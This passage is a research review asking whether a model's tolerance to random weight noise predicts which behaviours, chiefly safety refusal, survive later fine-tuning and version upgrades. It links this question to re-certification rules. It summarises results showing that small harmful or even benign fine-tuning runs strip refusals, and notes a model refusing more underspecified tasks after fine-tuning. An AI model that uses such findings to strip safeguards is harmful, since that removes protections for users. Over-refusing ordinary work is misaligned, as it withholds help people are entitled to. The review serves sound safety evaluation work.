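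The most obvious difference between released models is their size. Peng and colleagues found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. Chen and colleagues found hardly any basin in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and wider basins in larger models. Larger models might also forget less for another reason, such as needing smaller changes to learn a new task. Noise tolerance would then seem to predict retention only because both increase with size. Chen and colleagues conclude from their smoothing bound that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning, but they did not fine-tune models of different sizes to test this. In the four-task experiment of Bach and colleagues, the smallest of the three models, Qwen3-4B, gave the fewest harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning (16.6%), but it also belongs to a newer generation than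 the other two, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Llama 2 and Vicuna are better matched because both come from the same pretrained model with 7 billion weights, so neither size nor pretraining data can explain why one kept slightly more refusals. But their later training differed, as did their system prompts during the harmful fine-tuning. Llama 2's prompt included an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna's included only an instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers.

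The same fine-tuning settings may also move one model's weights further than another's, and none of the comparisons of VISAGE scores with later refusal corrects for this.

For a fairer comparison, researchers would give several copies of one pretrained model different safety training until all the copies refused equally often. They would then measure each copy's tolerance to weight noise, apply the same unrelated update to every copy, and record how far the weights moved.

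## Studies of other predictors

Several facts about an update might predict what a model will lose, including how far and in which direction the weights move, what data the update contains, and how the model's internal signals and answers change. A noise test is worth running only if it improves on the predictions these facts already give.

### The length of the update

The quadratic approximation implies that shortening an update without changing its direction should reduce the harm. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) observed this in *PEFT-Arena*, a comparison of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. One of the methods rotates the weight matrices instead of adding to them. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with this method lowered the model's average on general tests from 47.0% to 44.4%. Scaling the finished rotation back to a setting of 0.4, where 1 is the full update, raised the general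 average to 47.5% and the mathematics score from 46.9% to 48.1%.

An update's length is a poor guide to whether a behaviour will survive it when the updates being compared go in different directions. Chen and colleagues measured a short harmful update that soon broke refusal, but refusal held up well in the direction of the much longer update that produced Qwen2.5-7B's official long-context version.

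Training length can also predict the loss of one ability but not another. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 on either 100 or 5,000 ordinary instructions.

| | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests complied with | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Score on a broad test of knowledge | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |

The longer training almost certainly moved the weights further. It reduced the knowledge score nearly to the 25% expected from guessing, but refusal did not decline further because most of it was already gone.

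A developer can measure the length only after training, although the learning rate and the number of steps give a rough idea beforehand.

### The direction of alignment

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of the released chat model and called the difference the alignment direction. They measured how far they could move the chat model's weights before the model became unsafe, both along this direction and along the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

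| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance along the alignment direction | 0.129 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
| Tolerance along the harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| Unsafe answers after fine-tuning | 17.6% | 49.2% | 32.0% |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along the harmful one. Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a narrow basin. A test that averages over random directions would not detect this shape.

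But neither tolerance predicted which model would stay safest. Qwen tolerated the most movement in both directions and gave the most unsafe answers after fine-tuning. Ranking the three models by tolerance along the alignment direction gave the reverse of their safety ranking. That would happen by chance one time in six, and the distances may not be comparable between models, so this is only weak evidence against the measure.

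Yang and colleagues also used the direction as a defence by penalising the part of an update that is perpendicular to it. Across training sets containing 0% to 20% harmful data, this lowered Llama 2's average rate of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, with no loss of accuracy on the new task.

The defence may work mainly by keeping updates short. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every update is almost perpendicular to any given direction, and the harmful updates here were at about 89.96 degrees to the alignment direction. Penalising everything perpendicular to that direction is therefore close to penalising the whole update. This would also explain why unsafe answers stayed high when the researchers penalised only movement along the alignment direction, since there was hardly any. Lisa, an earlier defence that limits how far the weights drift, reduced unsafe answers only to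 14.5%, so the choice of direction may also help. But Lisa differs in other ways, and a plain penalty on update length would have been a better comparison.

Other evidence suggests that the directions in which alignment changed the weights have no special connection with safety. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the main alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They also found that updates from harmful training were never the ones that overlapped most with updates from safety training, and were sometimes the ones that overlapped least.

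### A pull towards earlier training

Fine-tuning may tend to return a model to its state before alignment. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that long early training shapes a model's behaviour deeply, and that alignment then moves it only a short way. The researchers used the model's training history to define a direction pointing back towards the earlier behaviour. This direction is defined in the model's internal signals, whereas the alignment direction in AsFT is defined in its weights.

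They measured how closely the change in these signals followed that direction, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The cosine was 0.43 after the first training step and 0.65 after both 20 and 100 steps. The share of the squared movement along the direction, which is the square of the cosine, therefore rose from about 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions, but that threshold is easy to exceed because random directions in a large space rarely align closely with any given direction.

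Blocking movement along the direction provides better evidence. It reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss of performance on the new task. However, the final cosine was −0.21, so the model had moved slightly the opposite way, which may account for some of the benefit. The paper does not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety.

This need not conflict with AsFT, which found that safety is robust along the line between the base model and the chat model. That robustness must end somewhere, because moving the weights all the way back along the line would restore the unaligned base model. An update can also push the model's internal signals back towards their earlier state even if it is nearly perpendicular to that line in the weights.

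Anyone with the necessary earlier versions of a model should be able to compute the reversion direction before an update. But if all ordinary updates move the model in that direction, the direction alone cannot predict which will do the most harm. The theory may be more useful for ranking behaviours, since it implies that the behaviours added last and with the least training are most at risk. Wen and Zhang's finding that edited facts usually fade before facts from pretraining is consistent with this.

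### Similarity between the old data and the new

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* argues that refusal is least durable when the later fine-tuning data resembles the data used to train refusal. Developers rarely publish their alignment data, so the researchers trained their own chat models from the Llama 2 base model. They mixed general instructions with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which were similar to the later fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it, or chosen at random. They measured similarity by comparing the base chat model's internal signals for the two sets of examples.

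After the later fine-tuning, models whose safety data resembled the new data were up to 10.33 percentage points more harmful than those whose safety data did not. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to refuse within a narrow range of examples, and new data from the same range overwrites this learning. The effect is modest compared with the variation between training runs. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, changing only the random seed typically changed compliance with harmful requests by 5 points, and by as much as 26.

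Similarity can also protect a behaviour. In *The Grokked Illusion*, updates did less damage when the new data resembled the original task. Whether similarity harms or protects a behaviour may depend on whether the old and new answers agree. A harmless request for a list of steps resembles a request for bomb-making instructions, but the new data teaches the model to answer the first, while the safety data taught it to refuse the second. New data that also contained refusals would reinforce the old behaviour, as the new data seems to have done in Glass and colleagues' experiment. The similarity score covers each question and answer together, so it does not distinguish these cases.

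Similarity within the new data may also matter. The researchers who studied safety data also sorted Alpaca's instructions into 20 groups and trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 examples from one group, which contained requests for lists. The model's harmfulness score rose from zero to 56.3%. Training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data raised it to only 40.7%.

An even simpler predictor is the kind of fine-tuning data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reports 105 fine-tuning runs with low-rank adapters across seven chat models, five harmless datasets and three random seeds. Three of the datasets contained general or programming instructions, and the other two contained mathematics problems or medical exam questions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 54 of the 63 runs on instructions, but in only 3 of the 42 runs on problems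 and exam questions.

A developer who predicted serious damage from instructions and none from the other data would have been right in 93 of the 105 runs, without testing any model. A noise test on the original model gives the same result whatever the dataset, so it can support only one forecast per model. The best possible forecast of that kind, the more common outcome for each model, would have been right in only 65 runs.

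### Distortion of internal representations

Training can move a model's internal signals a long way without doing much harm. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that harmless training moved them further than training that restored dangerous abilities. For example, if all the signals rotate together, the distances and angles between them stay the same, so examples the model represented similarly remain similar.

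Huang and colleagues therefore measured how much the signals for general test questions had changed, apart from the best-fitting rotation. Across 20 fine-tuned versions of two models, forgetting had a correlation of 0.71 with this distortion and −0.76 with a standard measure of similarity between the old and new signals.

One method, PiSSA, accounts for some of this. In a summary comparison, it distorted the signals more than twice as much as any of the four other methods and lost 34.6 points on general tests. Among the others, adapters caused slightly more distortion than training all the weights (0.181 compared with 0.164) but slightly less forgetting (16.0 points compared with 17.3). The correlation between distortion and forgetting fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared only the rank order of all 20 versions.

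These measurements and a probe that tracks the loss of refusal both require the updated model. A developer who has that model could test the behaviour directly, unless there is no good test for it.

### Direct comparisons

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) come closest to directly comparing predictors. They trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so two networks could be equally accurate while giving very different answers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's answers before and after the further training, and how much it had forgotten about clothing.

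The change in answers explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Other measures did much worse:

- 34% for the total change in the weights;
- 58% for the change in the weights when weighted by the Fisher information;
- 52% for the change in internal signals.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the change in answers mattered in itself by training the network on the set of correct answers closest to its original ones. This caused less forgetting than any other training they tried.

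The relationship is weaker in language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with them, the change in answers explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, so the change in answers explained about 27% of the variation, and a larger change did not always mean more forgetting.

No published study appears to have compared noise tolerance with these measures. The small-network experiment could not have made this comparison, because every run started from the same network and so would have had the same noise tolerance.

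| Predictor | What it needs | When a developer can know it | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise tolerance | The model and a test of the behaviour | Before the update | Pretraining recipes and a few released models |
| Kind of data | A description of the new data | Before the update | 105 adapter runs on seven chat models |
| Similarity of data | The alignment data and the new data | Before the update | Mainly chat models built from Llama 2 |
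| Tolerance along the alignment direction | The base and chat models | Before the update | Three chat models |
| Movement along the reversion direction | Earlier versions of the model and a trial run | After about 20 steps | Early stages of harmless fine-tuning |
| Update length | The weights before and after | After the update, with a rough estimate before | Image classifiers and language models |
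| Distortion of representations | Both models and general test questions | After the update | 20 fine-tuned versions of two models |
| Change in answers | Both models and the new task's data | During or after the update | A small network and several language models |

Noise tolerance could still improve predictions because it is a property of the model, while most of the other measures describe the update. It might help explain why the same update damages some models more than others.

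In the 105 adapter runs, the same three sets of instructions left Llama 3.1 complying with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, but Qwen3-32B with only 13% to 22%. Researchers could add noise to the weights of the seven original models and check whether those that tolerated it best also kept the most refusals in these runs. With only seven models, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

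## Evidence from successive model versions

Most of the updates described so far were short fine-tuning runs that researchers designed themselves. A developer's next release can involve far more training and sometimes a new network design. Much of the evidence about such changes comes from work on adapters, because people who train an adapter for one version of a model want to know whether it will work on the next.

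### Adapters copied to a newer base model

Copying an adapter from an old base model to a new one tests whether the adapter's behaviour survives the update. Let θ be the old base model's weights, δ the difference between the new base model and the old one, and a the change made by the adapter. The copy has weights θ + δ + a, the same as if the update δ were applied to the old adapted model, θ + a. This update differs from ordinary further fine-tuning because the developer trained δ without the adapter in place, so the training could not respond to the added behaviour.

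*ReLoRA* (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 and found that how well a copied adapter worked depended on the kind of update. In *PortLLM* (2024), copied adapters worked about as well as before, and sometimes better, after continued pretraining on instruction datasets such as OpenOrca. Those updates were tiny compared with pretraining on trillions of tokens.

Developers can also prepare an adapter for later versions of its base model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) masks some of the knowledge within the base model's layers and drops some across layers while the adapter trains. In tests on seven base models and 12 datasets, adapters trained this way kept their performance on updated versions without retraining. The method resembles training under weight noise, except that the disturbance imitates changes the researchers had seen in real updates.

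### Similarity between the old and new base models

A similarity probe compares the old and new base models on a set of prompts. If adapters carry over best between similar models, the probe's score could predict which upgrades will preserve them.

Researchers often build such a probe with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They give both models the same prompts, record the internal signals, and calculate how similar each prompt's signal is to every other prompt's within each model. CKA compares the two sets of similarities and is close to 1 if they closely match. It can compare models whose layers have different sizes, and Li and colleagues use it in LoRASuite to match the layers of an old model to those of a new one.

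Having few models is probably a greater weakness than having few prompts. *ACE* (2026), which uses CKA to group similar parts of a model, formed nearly the same groups from 512 tokens as from 10,000. Suppose a probe was tested on eight pairs of old and new models, and its score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well adapters carried over. That would barely exceed 0.738, the minimum for statistical significance at the 5% level with eight pairs, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.95. Eight pairs from the same model family would also provide less information than eight unrelated pairs.

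High similarity scores may also hide large changes. *AttnDiff* (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with six models derived from it, using one score based on weights (PCS) and another based on internal representations (REEF).

| Derived model | Tokens of later training | Similarity of weights | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.999 |
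| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.997 |
| CodeLLaMA | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.996 |

CodeLLaMA's training on 500 billion tokens changed the weights so much that treating the update as a small perturbation makes little sense. Yet its representation score was the same as the finance model's, which had trained on a hundred-thousandth as much text. The score is therefore useful for recognising a model's descendants but would not help predict which update did more damage. A probe meant to predict how well adapters carry over has to detect differences that this score misses.

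A probe needs the new base model. It produces one score for each pair of models, so it can indicate that adapters in general will fail but cannot rank the behaviours within one model.

### Moving a user's preferences to a new phone model

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters that store one person's preferences on a phone. It reports that Apple changed its on-device model at least three times in the year or so to June 2026, and that Apple ties each adapter to a particular model version.

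One test used a "refresh" of Qwen3-4B, in which the developer kept the network design but trained the weights further. The old model had adapters trained to tag films as 19 different users would. Copying these adapters to the new version lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 51.6% and made the results worse for 18 of the 19 users. With a general film-tagging adapter not tailored to any user, the new version scored 44.5%. Relative to that baseline, about half of the benefit of personalisation survived.

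Average accuracy understates the damage because newly correct answers offset some of the newly wrong ones. The negative flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, was 23% for the copied adapters. That is a loss of roughly 13 or 14 points of accuracy, partly offset by 6 points gained on films the old model had tagged wrongly. Even retraining on the users' labelled histories, which brought accuracy back to 58.3%, made 17% of the previously correct answers wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) extends this kind of comparison to generated text, where an answer can change without becoming simply right or wrong.

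In the other upgrades, Chen, Ni and colleagues could not copy the whole adapter. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, all of which use ordinary attention. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, of which 18 use a different mechanism, and its vocabulary is 63% larger. Many of the old weights therefore have no counterpart in the new model, so δ cannot be calculated. Phi-4-mini is closer to its predecessor, so they copied the parts of the adapter that still fitted, but this raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. For the Phi upgrade, they also implemented LoRASuite's mapping from the published equations. The mapped adapter scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. Li and colleagues had reported good results with the mapping on other upgrades.

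A behaviour can nevertheless survive an upgrade that replaces its weights. Heirloom runs the old personalised model on stored film descriptions, records the probability it gives each tag, and trains a new adapter to match those probabilities. Accuracy changed by +1.9, +0.6 and −0.3 points in the three upgrades to a new design. When the probabilities came from a model without the user's preferences, accuracy fell by 10.6 to 15.0 points. Training on only the old model's top tag for each film gave accuracy 1.8 to 3.3 points lower than training on all its probabilities. UpgradeBench (Chen and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark of upgrades to fine-tuned specialist models across successive Qwen generations. According to Chen, Ni and colleagues, it found that new labels from the old model can work nearly as well as the original ones.

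How well Heirloom works depends on how much of the user's data the phone has kept. A second task was to predict how users would rate products, with 450 training reviews for each of 100 users. Heirloom ended 0.9 points below the old model when it used 128 of each user's reviews and 0.7 points above it when it used all of them. For a behaviour that the developer retrains at every release, the training data and method are likely to matter more than how robust the behaviour was to perturbation of the old weights.

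### Which behaviours drift first

Thede and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how further training changes released models. Their CapTrack evaluation covers 28 benchmarks and 52 measures, divided into what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They applied it to seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion weights. They updated the models themselves, but the process resembles how a company adapts another developer's model. The table shows the average change after supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of legal and general instructions.

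| Behaviour | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (lists, tables and so on) | −41.3% | −6.9% | −46.5% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |

Formatting changed most in all three model families, followed by response length, although the size of the changes differed greatly. Some changes may be harmless or even welcome, since a lawyer might prefer shorter answers. Others are harder to justify, such as the 54.9% fall in Gemma's attempts at underspecified tasks, which happened because it refused more of them. Comprehension of supplied text and handling of long documents changed little.

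No noise test is therefore needed to list the behaviours that usually drift, although the list is imperfect because results sometimes differ between model families. Performance across languages fell by up to 29.4% in Llama and also fell in Qwen, but Gemma was largely unaffected. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Replacing the legal data with general instructions protected some behaviours but made others worse.

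Noise tolerance could be most informative where model families differ. If, before any legal training, noise damaged Llama's performance across languages much more than Gemma's, the test would have predicted something that a general list could not. Researchers could check this now, because the models and the benchmark's code and data are public.

### What a version record contains

To use any predictor across releases, an assessor has to know which earlier model each release was built from and what happened in between. A version record can hold four kinds of information.

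- **File hashes.** A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file almost always changes the whole code, so matching hashes show that two files are identical. Different hashes do not show how much the model changed, since rounding one weight and retraining all of them both produce a new code.
- **Parentage.** The record names the earlier model or models. There may be several, as with OLMo-2-7B, whose released base model is the average of three training runs, according to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026).
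- **Training steps.** These include the data, the number of tokens, the method and the learning rate. The same paper could study 15 stages of OLMo-2-7B, from 1 billion tokens of pretraining to the final chat model, because the developers had published the intermediate versions.
- **Behavioural tests.** These should include answers to individual prompts as well as average scores, or nobody can calculate negative flips later.

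*Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) describes an automated system that keeps much of this information. For each decision, it records the parent model, the update, hashes and the cost, along with test results for any runs it carries out. It accepts a new version only if that version meets its target, stays within every limit on what may be lost and has no serious failure. Otherwise, it keeps the parent.

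Whether a behaviour survives an update can depend on how the update is trained. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model whose reasoning adapter had trained repeatedly on the same solutions. The reasoning skill was fragile when the researchers continued to train that adapter, but it survived when they merged the adapter into the base weights, as a developer might before a release, and trained a new one for one pass through the data. Merging alone barely changed the model's probabilities, so the difference came from how the training continued.

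If a model's origin isn't recorded, its weights can sometimes show which model it came from, but heavy modification makes this harder. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one weight-based comparison almost completely failed to identify models after pruning.

### A list of behaviours to retest first

A developer could add each behaviour's noise tolerance to the version record. After an update, an assessor would first check the behaviours that the new training data seems to oppose, then those with the lowest tolerance. The opposed behaviours come first because, in the theory and experiments above, noise tolerance was least informative about them. Among the rest, low tolerance is at least a plausible warning that a behaviour may not survive.

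Such a list is easy to evaluate. Suppose a model has 20 approved behaviours, an update damages four of them, and the assessor has time to retest only five at first. Choosing five at random would find one damaged behaviour on average. Over many updates, the noise-based list would have to find an average of clearly more than one per update, and also do better than a list based on CapTrack's averages. Otherwise the developer would gain nothing from the extra noise tests.

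The developer would also have to measure tolerance again for each version. Two versions might both refuse 98% of harmful requests, while the second tolerates only half as much noise in its weights. A test of refusal rates would show no change, but the second version might be more vulnerable to the next update. Comparing their tolerance requires either the old weights, for which a hash is no substitute, or an old result obtained with exactly the same noise and prompts.

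### Identifying marks trained to withstand weight changes

Watermarks and fingerprints provide a more direct test of whether training for weight robustness helps an added behaviour survive. Model owners add these marks to recognise copies, and want them to survive any further training by others. Bansal and colleagues' noise-trained watermark, described earlier, outlasted older kinds.

*Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023) trained watermarks in image classifiers to withstand harmful weight perturbations. Both these watermarks and ordinary ones started above 99%. After fine-tuning, 96.6% of the robust mark remained, compared with 56.8% of the ordinary one. Training the classifier to withstand altered images instead of altered weights left only 20.6% in one version and 46.2% in another. Robustness to weight changes therefore seems to explain why more of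 the watermark survived, although these perturbations were chosen to do harm, which made them a stronger test than random noise.

*Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) watermarked the image generator StyleGAN2 using different amounts of weight noise during training. More noise helped the watermark survive fine-tuning up to a point, beyond which survival fell sharply. The paper's explanation is that training with heavy noise changes the model so much that later fine-tuning has larger gradients, moves the weights further and takes them out of the flat region sooner. Across those settings, the width of the region alone would be a misleading guide to retention.

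*WaterMAS* (2024) appears to take the opposite approach by making the loss sharp in the weights that carry the watermark. The two designs are compatible if they concern different losses. An owner wants weight changes to do little damage to the watermark, but also wants changes to the marked weights to harm the model's ordinary performance. A noise test of the watermark alone would measure only how well it withstands weight changes.

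No language-model mark trained directly on weight noise seems to have been published. Marks of other kinds have a mixed record. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, found that existing watermarks for open models did not last through common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Later designs have done better:

- *KinGuard* (2026) stores its mark as knowledge spread over related facts. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions completely erased one rival mark, which used secret trigger phrases, but KinGuard's mark survived better.
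- Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, put invented facts into the training data. The model could still answer questions about them after continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.
- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that nearly all of its marks in models with 3 and 7 billion weights survived three passes of fine-tuning. It tested ten marked copies of each model and found slightly more losses in smaller ones.

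These results fit the earlier finding that how a model acquires a behaviour affects how long the behaviour lasts. They provide little evidence about noise tolerance, which would need to be measured for each mark before fine-tuning. Marks are also easier to preserve than refusal in one respect, because ordinary training data rarely contradicts an invented fact or a secret trigger.

Tests with random noise can also underestimate how much deliberate changes would damage a mark. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models from patterns already in their weights. Changes aimed at the dominant directions of those patterns weakened the fingerprint more than random changes of the same size.

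### Models available only through an interface

Outsiders can use many commercial models only by sending prompts and receiving answers, so they cannot add noise to the weights, measure how far an update moved them, or compare internal signals. The developer would have to run the noise test or let an assessor run it on the developer's computers. The assessor would also need a way to confirm that the tested weights are the ones in service.

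Outsiders can still repeat behavioural tests and look for signs that the model has changed. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) shows that the text a model produces can identify it, even among closely related models, but that neighbouring adapter variants can be hard to tell apart. Identification is much harder on tasks that leave little freedom in the wording, such as rewriting a passage. An outsider might therefore notice that a developer has switched to a new base model but miss a small fine-tuning update. Small updates can remove refusals, so the behavioural tests are worth repeating even when no change is detected.

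## What the findings can support in re-certification

Re-certification means deciding again, after an update, whether a model still meets the requirements for its original approval. Regulators already require a new assessment after some changes, but none of the provisions described below mentions weight perturbation. On present evidence, a noise test could help an assessor choose which behaviours to retest first. It cannot replace the retests, and a limit on weight changes based on it would be far too generous.

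### When a changed model needs a new assessment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and a manufacturer generally has to apply to it again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how to get such changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the specific changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan will probably need one.

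The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers test the intended improvement and also check that the modified device still meets specifications that the change did not target but could affect. It also recommends comparing the modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. Suppose a manufacturer allows a score to fall by 3 points, and each of five updates lowers it by 2. Every update would pass a comparison with the last version alone, although the total fall is 10 points. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the check on untargeted specifications.

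The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it complies with the Act, after a substantial modification. According to the Commission's *Recital 128* page, a substantial modification is any change that may affect compliance or any change of intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are exempt if the provider planned them and assessed them at the original assessment.

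A change of purpose can trigger new duties even if nobody changes the weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, gives the example of a system repurposed for a high-risk area. Noise tolerance is irrelevant to such a change.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

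The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rules for these models, which already apply to new models. Everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new round of fine-tuning does not create a new model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider has to assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

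The full text, republished by PPC Land (2025), sets out a different test for another company that modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

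Refusal can disappear long before an update reaches the threshold of a third of the original compute. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens would reach the threshold after about another trillion. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama 3.1's refusals with 100 ordinary instructions. The threshold helps decide who has the legal duties, but an update below it may still have removed an important behaviour.

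California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, broadly those trained with the most compute. One of its provisions, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Each large developer must also explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to report, as the section does not define the term.

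A developer could in principle include a noise test in that explanation, but the test is unsuited to deciding when to reassess a model, because the old model's noise tolerance is the same whether the developer then trains one layer for ten steps or retrains the whole network. A trigger for reassessment has to depend on the update or on how the updated model behaves.

### Replacing a retest

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that fully revalidating a model is often impractical, because it takes too much compute or time or because the necessary data is no longer accessible. A developer might therefore want behaviours with high noise tolerance to keep their approval without a retest.

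No published study appears to show that robustness to weight perturbation predicts which of one model's added behaviours will survive later fine-tuning. The same edit to a model's weights can survive one kind of later training but fade under another. Glass and colleagues recommend validating such edits again after any further training.

Even a perfect forecast of which behaviours survive an update would give regulators only part of the information they need. An update can also add abilities, and California requires large developers to assess whether their models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Adding noise to the old weights can't reveal an ability that the model will gain later. The forecast would also be insufficient for medical software, because the FDA wants to know how the modified device performs.

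### Choosing what to retest first

If the developer will retest every behaviour before release, a bad ranking only wastes time. With a good ranking, the developer can find a failure early and abandon or repair the update before running the remaining tests.

Testing the most fragile behaviours first saves the most tests when losses are rare. Suppose an update destroys one of 40 behaviours. Testing in random order finds it after 20.5 tests on average. If the noise test reliably placed it somewhere among the 12 most fragile, testing those first would reduce the average to 6.5. With ten lost behaviours, random order already finds the first after about 3.7 tests on average, so testing by fragility could save only a few.

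The evidence can support using this ranking in re-certification, provided that the developer treats it as provisional and first checks the behaviours that conflict with the new data. Random damage to the weights predicted the order in which abilities failed under compression, and a pretraining recipe that reduced damage from noise usually reduced forgetting too. Neither result covers several behaviours added to one model, but both make low tolerance to perturbation a reasonable warning sign.

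This use can easily turn into replacing some of the tests. If the developer runs out of time after 12 tests and releases the model, it has in effect relied on the noise test to approve the other 28 behaviours. The FDA lets manufacturers propose a subset of the original tests for a planned change if they describe the difference and justify it. A noise ranking could be part of that justification only after someone had shown that it worked for that device and that kind of change.

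### Setting a limit on updates

A developer could also agree in advance to run a full retest after any update that moves the weights beyond a set limit. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for updates that software applies automatically, and a limit on weight changes could be one such boundary.

Noise tolerance is a dangerous basis for a limit on update length. By Chen and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a limit equal to the length of the noise that refusal withstood would have allowed an update about 3,500 times as long as the one produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples. Such training quickly broke refusal. The paper's numbers are inconsistent and might overstate the noise tenfold, but the limit would then still allow an update about 350 times as long.

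A certified region such as a locally invariant domain would be a sound limit for the behaviour it covers, but researchers have found useful ones only for small networks and for classifiers attached to larger models. For a whole language model, the developer could set the limit at the length of the shortest past update that caused a behaviour to be lost. Any update that crosses this limit should trigger a full retest, but the developer should still retest the most important behaviours after shorter updates. The limit would cause some false alarms, since some long updates, such as the one behind Qwen's long-context version, seem to do refusal little harm.

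The developer should measure the model's distance from the last fully tested version. Otherwise, a series of small updates could move the model far from that version without triggering a retest.

### Validating a noise test

Before relying on a noise test even for setting priorities, an assessor could check it as follows.

1. List the behaviours. For each one, write down the prompts, the scoring method and the fall in score that counts as a loss.
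2. Choose how to scale the noise, how many random draws to use, and the tolerance below which the test flags a behaviour as fragile. Record these choices before anyone runs the updates.
3. Measure the tolerance of every behaviour in the current model.
4. Apply several realistic updates to separate copies of that model, each with more than one random seed.
5. Retest every behaviour in every copy, including the ones that the noise test cleared.
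6. Report the rank correlation between tolerance and retention for each update, and count the losses that the noise test missed.

The assessor can use past updates to choose the noise settings but needs new updates for the validation. The FDA similarly tells manufacturers to keep test data separate from the data they use to develop the model. The number of draws also matters. Badkur and Dak found that refusal scores can need many more draws than other scores.

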